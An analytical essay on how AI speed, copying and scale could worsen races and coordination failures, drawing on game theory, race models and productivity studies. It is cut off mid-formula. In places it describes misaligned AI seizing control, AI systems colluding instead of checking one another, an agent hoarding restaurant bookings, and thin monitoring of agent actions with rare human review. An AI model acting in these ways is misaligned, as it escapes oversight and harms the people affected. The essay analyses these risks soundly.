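# How AI speed and replicability could change races and other coordination failures

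## Collective-action failures in human organisations and the comparison with AI

A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Overfishing and arms races are standard examples. Game theorists, economists and political scientists have studied such problems since the middle of the twentieth century, almost always with people, firms or states as the parties. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new kind of participant. A trained AI system can work through a chain of steps faster than a person can, and its owner can run many copies at once, without breaks, paying only for computing power. Some researchers expect these differences to make races and other coordination failures worse, while others expect AI to ease some of the failures. A third group thinks the differences matter less than they seem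 to, because companies and governments already do things that no individual could do, and people mostly cope with the results.

### The basic games

The best-known collective-action problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game between two players. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two bank robbers are held in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

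Game theorists usually use points instead of prison terms, commonly 5, 3, 1 and 0. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In each cell below, Row's points come first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row therefore scores more by defecting whatever Column does, and the same reasoning applies to Column. Both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by changing moves alone, so joint defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order would produce the same dilemma. The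 exact values start to matter when the players meet repeatedly. With these values, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points a round, which is less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

The argument holds even without malice or misunderstanding between the players. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs. But the argument assumes that the players cannot bind themselves to an agreement and that they play only once. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect every time. When the game is repeated, a player can use his next move to punish or reward the other's last one.

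A race is a contest in which each party gains by arriving first and can go faster by taking less care. For example, two newspapers may have the same unconfirmed story. Each editor would rather spend another day checking it, but prints tonight because the other might. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if being first is worth more than the added risk of an error. If a mistake would ruin the paper, both editors wait. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, has described AI development as a race through a minefield. As van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise it in their newsletter *Future Matters*, each developer has an incentive to beat the others, but moving quickly endangers all of them. This race is worse than the newspapers' because a careful newspaper escapes blame for its rival's error, whereas a careful runner in a minefield can still be killed by someone else's haste.

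An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace founded, gives an example in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a drastic and lasting loss of human influence over the future.) A company could switch to a less dangerous pesticide, but the safer product costs more, so the company would lose business to a seller who uses the cheaper one, and the neighbours would be no better off. The companies might be content with this outcome, in which case an agreement among them would not change it. Someone else, usually a court or a regulator, has to represent the neighbours' interest.

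A shared resource is one that many can use, with each user bearing only part of the loss they cause. Suppose ten boats fish one lake. An extra tonne of fish sells for 10, but taking it reduces the value of future catches by 20, a loss that all ten boats share equally. The boat that takes the tonne gains 10 and bears 2 of the loss, for a net gain of 8. If all ten boats take an extra tonne, each gains 10 and loses 20, so each ends up 10 worse off even though every decision was profitable for the boat that made it. The numbers are invented, but shared-resource problems usually have this structure.

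### Grace's objection from corporations

Human organisations have been getting into all of these situations for a long time, and humanity is still here. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses this as an objection to the standard argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The argument has three steps. First, people will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Second, the goals will probably be bad, because nobody knows how to specify human values or reliably make a system adopt a given goal. Third, a set of capable systems with bad goals would take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating power and resources over time.

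Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument, and most of it still made sense. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the aims society would want, and "maximise company revenue" is the sort of aim that works for a while and does damage later. Corporations can do things far beyond any individual, and they seek power. The same three steps therefore imply that corporations are an existential threat. Grace grants that a couple of parts do not carry over, though she thinks they are inessential. She argues that hardly anyone believes the conclusion. Corporations cause real problems, but people and other organised groups have kept those problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", in her words.

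This argument by absurd consequence puts a burden of explanation on whoever makes the standard argument, but it does not directly show whether AI is safe. Grace lists some possible reasons why corporations have not destroyed the world: they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, and they may not be clever or coherent enough. If one of these is the real explanation, the standard argument should include it as a premise, along with some reason to think that AI systems will be different in that respect. Grace called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

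Someone who makes a more modest claim, such as that AI will worsen arms races or deplete free public services, also has to explain which difference between AI and existing organisations would cause this, and how.

### Differences that might matter

The fullest list of candidates is in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). It starts by observing that a corporation is superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing designs a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could only have played about as well as its strongest player, who would have been weaker than the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game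 against "the World", a large number of people playing as a team.

Speed is the clearest case. Hiring more people does not make any of them think faster, so a corporation has no basic speed advantage over its own staff. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, makes the same point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. No number of employees could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

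For contrast, the Arbital article uses the paperclip maximiser, a stock thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a system could work much faster through steps that have to follow one another. It could add coordinated copies of itself as more computing power became available, whereas a corporation has to recruit strangers who communicate by talking and writing. It could also act before people or corporations had time to react. If the leading project is only two calendar months ahead of the next when its AI becomes able to improve itself, the AI's speed could turn that gap into an enormous lead.

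The article also explains well why corporations behave as tolerably as they do. A corporation faces pressure from other corporations of equal size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of humans who think at the same speed as its own managers. Much of this pressure falls on individuals. An executive who breaks the law for the company may go to prison, while most of the profit goes to other people. Even if a company succeeded in assassinating a rival's chief executive, the people who took the greatest legal risk would not get all of the benefit. Even tobacco companies employ people who would balk at a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves.

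The article names differences, as Grace asked, but it describes an imagined machine and assumes some of the properties its argument most depends on, in particular that the copies cooperate perfectly. The passage about checks also suggests a similarity. If the presence of equals restrains a corporation, then an AI system surrounded by others of about the same speed and ability is in much the same position. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a similar counterargument that people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are, and could likewise keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and have the systems compete for their business. On this view, speed and copying become dangerous mainly when one system gets far ahead of the rest, or when systems that ought to check one another work together.

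In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity as a whole. A corporation consists of relatively few people, who only partly share each other's aims and are hard to coordinate, so it cannot keep growing in ability simply by getting larger. Jenner and Treutlein think developers could keep extending the capabilities of AI systems well past that point.

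Jenner and Treutlein make an aside that is more relevant to races than their main reply. They think economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, through a race to the bottom in which each competitor drops a standard because the others have. But this seems to them to happen far more slowly than gains in AI capability, if it happens at all. They offer no measurements, so the reader can reasonably doubt this judgement. If it is right, corporations may have been tolerable because competition among them, though dangerous all along, was slow enough for legislatures and courts to respond. Lawmakers and judges had decades to catch up with the factory and the limited company.

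Grace's choice of corporations also matters, because the governments of the United States and China are larger and stronger than any company, and their record is worse. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them more than once. Some have seized enormous power at home and brought disaster on their own people. Companies look safe partly because states restrain them. No government would let a large company keep nuclear weapons, and it is at least plausible that some company would keep them if it could. No comparable authority restrains the states themselves. The record of states still doesn't settle the argument in favour of alarm, since no government has ever ruled everyone, none has lasted forever, and the arsenals have not ended civilisation. But the claim that people keep large organisations under control is true mostly of organisations that have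 a government over them.

### Whether AI makes competition worse

Unlike the standard argument that Grace examined, the argument about competition does not assume that AI systems have bad goals. AI Impacts gives it two premises. The first is that competition can produce outcomes that none of the parties wants. This can happen through selection, because the behaviour that survives best spreads whether or not anyone likes it. It can also happen in high-stakes situations where the best strategy for a well-meaning party is risky for everyone, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. The second premise is that AI will make the relevant competitions more intense.

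The prisoner's dilemma and the fishing lake are enough to establish the first premise, but the second needs a mechanism. The group's longer article offers one that does not involve malicious machines. Shoppers today do not have the attention to compare every price, so companies have some room to treat their workers better than they have to. If AI tools make comparison effortless, companies will need the lowest price to survive, and many workers will end up with worse jobs in exchange for small savings to customers. The pesticide example is similar. Companies that can use AI to search for better pesticides can also search for pesticides whose harms are harder to trace back to them, and competition may then force other companies to do the same.

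AI Impacts notes, however, that advanced AI could also improve such situations, and that it is not obvious which effect is larger. Parties in an arms race may race less if they know more about who is ahead, since racing requires some doubt about who will win. AI agents that respond to attacks might make a nuclear standoff more or less stable. The group adds that even if AI made competition worse overall, the harm would not necessarily be existential, and that it knows of no case in which such dynamics have led to an outcome that bad.

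This counterargument seems right but incomplete. "AI will intensify competition" is a claim about a great many different situations, and we can't work out the net effect from either the shopper mechanism or the arms-race mechanism. The net effect may not even be useful to know. If AI makes a thousand small bargains easier and one arms race harder to stop, counting situations would be a poor way to predict how things turn out.

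*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which cooperation goes wrong. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same goal, such as two drivers who both want to avoid a crash but swerve into each other. Conflict, used more broadly than in everyday speech, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one could do better without making another worse off. The prisoner's dilemma, the race and the overfished lake are all examples. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose, as when rival firms fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They warn that the same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse, because those failures arise from the agents' goals.

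Their own experiment on miscoordination used GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They tuned one version on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two tuned versions failed to clear a path 31 times, while untuned versions failed twice. The experimenters created the disagreement through training, so the result doesn't show how often such failures would occur on a real road. It does suggest that sameness can help, because agents that come from one model, with no further tuning, are less likely to have clashing habits.

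### The four differences defined

Serial speed is how fast one mind or program completes steps that must follow one another. Adding workers does not raise it, so it is the feature of AI that existing organisations are least able to imitate. It is also the basis for another argument on the list from AI Impacts, that events could come to move too fast for people to make considered choices about them. The list includes the reply that AI may also speed up the ways in which people take part.

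Replicability is the ease with which a trained AI system, including its skills, can be copied for the price of computing power. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find another person who has been trained for years. An AI developer pays for training once and, as Hammond and colleagues point out, can then spread the cost over millions of instances, or running copies of the model. Many instances can run from the same stored weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

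Scale is the number of copies running at once and the total work they do. It differs from replicability because a developer may be able to copy a model freely and still lack the chips to run many copies. Grace observes that AI systems whose combined ability only slightly exceeded that of the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could, and that the standard argument does not establish where between these the total will fall. Scale can also turn a harmless habit into a nuisance. A person might book tables at two restaurants and cancel one later. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide in the evening.

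Continuous operation means working at all hours without rest, shifts or holidays. Organisations such as hospitals and power stations already come close to this, so AI is less novel in this respect than in its speed. But they need people who are willing to work nights, and a handover at each change of shift. An AI agent can work on a single task through the night and the weekend, including when the people who would notice a mistake are not at work.

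## How large the differences are and what limits them

Continuous operation is the easiest of the four differences to quantify. A week has 168 hours, so a system that never stops works 4.2 times as long as an employee on a standard 40-hour week. This factor is modest, and employers who run night shifts already match it. Most don't, because the work can usually wait until morning. With cheap AI agents, ordinary offices could start working through the night too.

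Estimates of AI speed and scale vary by factors of ten depending on the task, the model and what counts as a worker.

### Speed in words and in finished tasks

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. A model that produces 80 tokens a second writes 60 words a second, or 3,600 a minute. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and types perhaps 40. On these rough figures, the model writes 90 times as fast as a person types and 15 times as fast as a person reads. It finishes a 10,000-word document in under three minutes, and a person then needs about 42 minutes to read it. Some models are several times slower or faster, but even a slow one produces more text than one person can check.

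Few jobs consist of typing, however, and the advantage is smaller when measured by finished tasks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as fast if a day is eight working hours. Claude presumably spent some of that time waiting for test jobs to run, and a faster model would not have shortened the wait. The typical speedup may well be smaller, since Anthropic chose the example and sells Claude.

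Another result in the same report came mostly from scale rather than speed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97%, but they used 800 hours of combined running time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

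METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic says this figure doubles about every four months, and Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, managed 12-hour tasks. This widely quoted statistic is easy to mistake for a measure of speed, but a model would get the same score whether it took twelve minutes or twelve days to do a task.

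### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

The best public figure for scale comes from measurements that Anthropic released in September 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. If that number held day and night, the agents worked about five million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people working full time. This compares only hours. Agents can waste time just as people can, and nobody has published a good way to convert agent hours into human hours.

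The same figures give some idea of how little of this activity people can watch. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or around 370 a second. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system goes through the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checking. Staff see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, and Anthropic has to rely on software to check the rest.

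### How many copies the training chips could run

A developer can run a finished model on the same chips that trained it. This gives a rough ceiling on the number of copies:

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × compute per second per copy)

Suppose training a model took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, and running one copy takes 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training chips performed about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, the same chips could run about 2.9 million copies at once.

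Both inputs are illustrative, and the second is questionable. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for each token it writes. By that rule, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 100 tokens a second performs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. If it used a trillion parameters per token, the maximum number of copies would fall to 290,000.

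Chips also run a model less efficiently than they train it. In training, they can process long stretches of text at once, but a running model has to finish each token before it starts the next, and much of the hardware sits idle while the weights load from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the estimate falls from 2.9 million copies to 290,000. If the model is also ten times larger, it falls to 29,000. The method gives only a rough order of magnitude, which could itself be off by a factor of a hundred. Its lowest result is close to the number of agents on Anthropic's platform, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because Anthropic has not published the inputs.

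Still, by this calculation, a developer that can afford to train a frontier model already has enough chips to run a very large workforce of copies, so replicability and scale go together in practice.

Running those copies takes chips, power and money. At the $22.50 per agent-hour of Anthropic's experiment, 290,000 copies would cost $6.5 million an hour, or about $1.1 billion a week. A developer with its own chips would pay less, and prices fall over time. But copies used for one purpose can't be used for another at the same time, and paying customers want them too. *Our latest work*, a list of publications from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, includes a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that lasts, the number of copies anyone can run depends on how many chips they can pay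 for.

### Amdahl's law

The main objection to all of these numbers is that faster thinking need not mean faster events. Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Suppose a firm takes ten days to change its product, eight for writing the change and two for approving it. If the writing becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.08 days instead of eight. The approval still takes two days, so the whole change takes 2.08 days. The firm is 4.8 times faster, and even instantaneous writing would make it only 5 times faster.

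| Share of the process that speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The usual statement of the objection leaves out how much the last few slow steps matter. In the table, when 80% of a process is sped up, going from 10 times to 100 times faster on that part adds little to the overall speed, but when 99% is sped up, the same change makes the whole process more than five times faster. A process can therefore look stuck for years and then move very quickly once someone automates or removes the remaining slow steps.

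Anthropic reports that Amdahl's law applies to its own organisation. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a METR finding that the company develops its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double in speed if research labour became about five times faster. By Amdahl's formula, that would mean labour accounts for a little over 60% of the process.

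### What happened to software output

Software is the best place to look for such bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. Programmers save changes in bundles called commits, then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. They occasionally package the whole project as a numbered release for users.

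Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. They used developers from a year earlier because many who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, then agents that edit code alongside the developer, then agents that work alone on an assigned task. The figures below show average output relative to its earlier level, after adding up the effects of all three generations.

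| Stage of the work | Output after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, with sharp growth in Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and more of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find and try them, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

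Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage before with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one ingredient is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two ingredients, chosen here only to keep the sums simple, the formula for one stage is

output = (½M⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

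where M is the material coming in and H is the human effort. If both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the material alone raises output to 1.21. An unlimited supply of material raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to review and finish whatever goes out. Doubling both ingredients doubles the output.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly overstates the gap. Agents that work alone could not publish releases, so they raise the first figure but not the second. Without them, the figures are roughly 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap. The estimate for releases also varies by tool, from 29% for adopters of Claude Code to about zero for adopters of OpenAI's Codex. The observations end in December 2025, before the stronger models of 2026. The effect on commits had just risen sharply with the release of a new model, so the effects on later stages may have changed since.

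*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company for longer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and the company hit its target in the tenth month. Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave gains of less than 20%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with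 use.

The median pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers' gain did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Work outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of activity, but longer hours alone did not produce the gain. Old code seems to be a separate bottleneck. The gain was about 44% in newer projects and only 12% in projects from before 2022, and the second figure could be due to chance.

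### What the company did about review

The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The merge rate barely changed because the company relied less on human review, which by Amdahl's law should otherwise have held everything up. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and most of the added work for reviewers went into approving changes without comment.

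As far as He and colleagues could measure, code quality did not suffer. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes more often than new features did. But these coarse measures would miss security holes, outages and code that nobody understands a year later. Much of the old human review may have been a formality, or the harm may not have shown up yet.

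*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides similar evidence from public AI projects, covering 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The typical rate for AI-written pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among a group of contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% later. The drop in review therefore seems to come from a minority of very active contributors rather than a general change of habits.

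These findings weaken the objection from bottlenecks. In Amdahl's law, the slow step is fixed. That is right for a step that depends on physics or biology, but a human review slows the process only as long as somebody requires it. When one stage speeds up, the people in charge come under pressure to drop or automate the next one, and a checking step is the easiest to drop because the product can ship without it.

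### The debate over AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much broader case that AI's effects will arrive slowly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so laboratory progress, however fast, affects the world only as quickly as organisations put the results to use. Organisations, they argue, are slow to do this where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, quotes the essay at length in a reply.

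Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute much of this to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation they may face. A tool for detecting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They argue that safety also limits how fast AI systems can learn in the real world. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because they have to learn on real roads and nobody can safely increase the amount of driving that quickly. They also doubt that widespread use means heavy use.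 Around 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, whereas the least cautious ones will set the pace. A hospital has to buy and approve a sepsis tool and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner took it down briefly, and people kept using it after it returned. The group argues that most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without affecting its forecast, which depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation of what they do internally. Teenagers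 learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the two decades spent on self-driving cars to how inefficiently present systems learn from data, which could improve.

The reply about driving is weaker than the rest. Even if a car learned to drive in an afternoon, its developers would still need a great many miles of driving to show that its accident rate was very low. But the point about the least cautious users is a good one where parties compete directly. Although one reckless hospital does not force others to be reckless, an AI developer or army that drops a check may well force its rivals to do the same, which makes the average speed of adoption the wrong measure.

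The company that He and colleagues studied gives some support to each side. Its leadership ordered the adoption of AI tools and placed no limit on spending for them, yet the company took ten months to double a measure that is a weak indicator of the work's value. That is slow compared with the rate at which new models come out, but much faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in high-stakes fields. They would agree, though, that a software company is an easy case for adoption.

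### Which failures have a slow step in the way

The debate is easier to settle one activity at a time. For each, it helps to know which step still takes time and whether a party in a hurry could skip it.

| Activity | What still takes time | Can a hurried party leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by computer | Almost nothing between decision and trade | There is little to leave out |
| Sending requests to websites | The capacity of the server | The sender leaves this to the site's owner |
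| Writing and changing software | Testing and human review | Largely yes |
| Developing new AI models | Chips, experiments, safety tests | Only the safety tests |
| Approving medicines | Trials and long-term effects | Only if regulators allow it |
| Building up weapons | Factories, materials, field tests | Field tests, at some risk |
| Elections and treaties | Legal calendars, negotiation, ratification | Rarely |

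The first two rows have no physical or institutional step that would slow the parties down, so the speed and number of AI systems affect events almost directly. Harm in markets can therefore spread faster than the people responsible for them can respond. Network traffic has already grown sharply without anyone having to build a factory or pass a law. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

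The objection is strongest for the cases at the bottom of the table. According to Anthropic's report, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. A fishing fleet with perfect software still needs boats, and an arms race still needs steel and explosives. AI could make such contests worse by improving designs or planning, but this would take months or years, which leaves time for the usual remedies.

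A slow step protects people only if it slows the harm more than the response. Suppose a software flaw becomes public, and attackers need ten days to work out how to exploit it, the same time defenders need to write, test and install a fix. If AI then makes all of the attackers' work 100 times faster, but only half of the defenders' work, the attackers finish in under two and a half hours. The defenders finish in about five days instead of ten, and are exposed for nearly all of that time. A similar imbalance exists in practice. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in important software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough.

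## The race between developers when AI speeds up AI research

A developer in a hurry can skip safety tests, though not the chips or experiments that a new AI system needs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this temptation, and much of the later work on AI races extends the model or disputes its assumptions. The model does not include a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But such a loop would probably widen the leader's lead and make losing worse, and the model yields a definite result for the effect of each change.

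### Why a leader cuts corners

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

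A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can still win by setting its own safety just below *s − D*. It then gets about *s − D*, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners to win is therefore worthwhile for the follower when

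s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to *s* > *D/e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to do this, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

As long as *D* is less than *e*, the follower's safety is *D* below the leader's. This makes their scores equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower's safety is 0.2. It could win by lowering its safety slightly, but its payoff would be about 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.4). Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. Either halving the lead to 0.1 or doubling the enmity to 1 raises the risk to 80%.

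In this model, a feedback loop can therefore make the race safer by widening leads, but it makes the race more dangerous if it raises the stakes of losing. If the loop doubled both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay at 60%.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The average risk also depends on what the teams know.

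If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', every team chooses the same safety level *s* and has a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each win taken from a rival is worth *es*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

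If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. Its safety is *c*/(*en − e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. The danger then comes from races where all the teams are weak, because the winner will be a weak team that took large risks. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from races where the top two teams are close, as in the example above.

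Putting numbers into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest throughout when developers know neither their own capability nor a rival's, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When developers know their own capability, also knowing a rival's lowers the risk in the first column and raises it in the second, because the other numbers differ.

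More teams usually mean more danger, since each has less chance of winning with its precautions intact and the top two are more likely to be close. But more teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because at least one of the five will probably be strong. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers similarly shifts them towards speed.

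### When small leads decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, which has two states as the players, the chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

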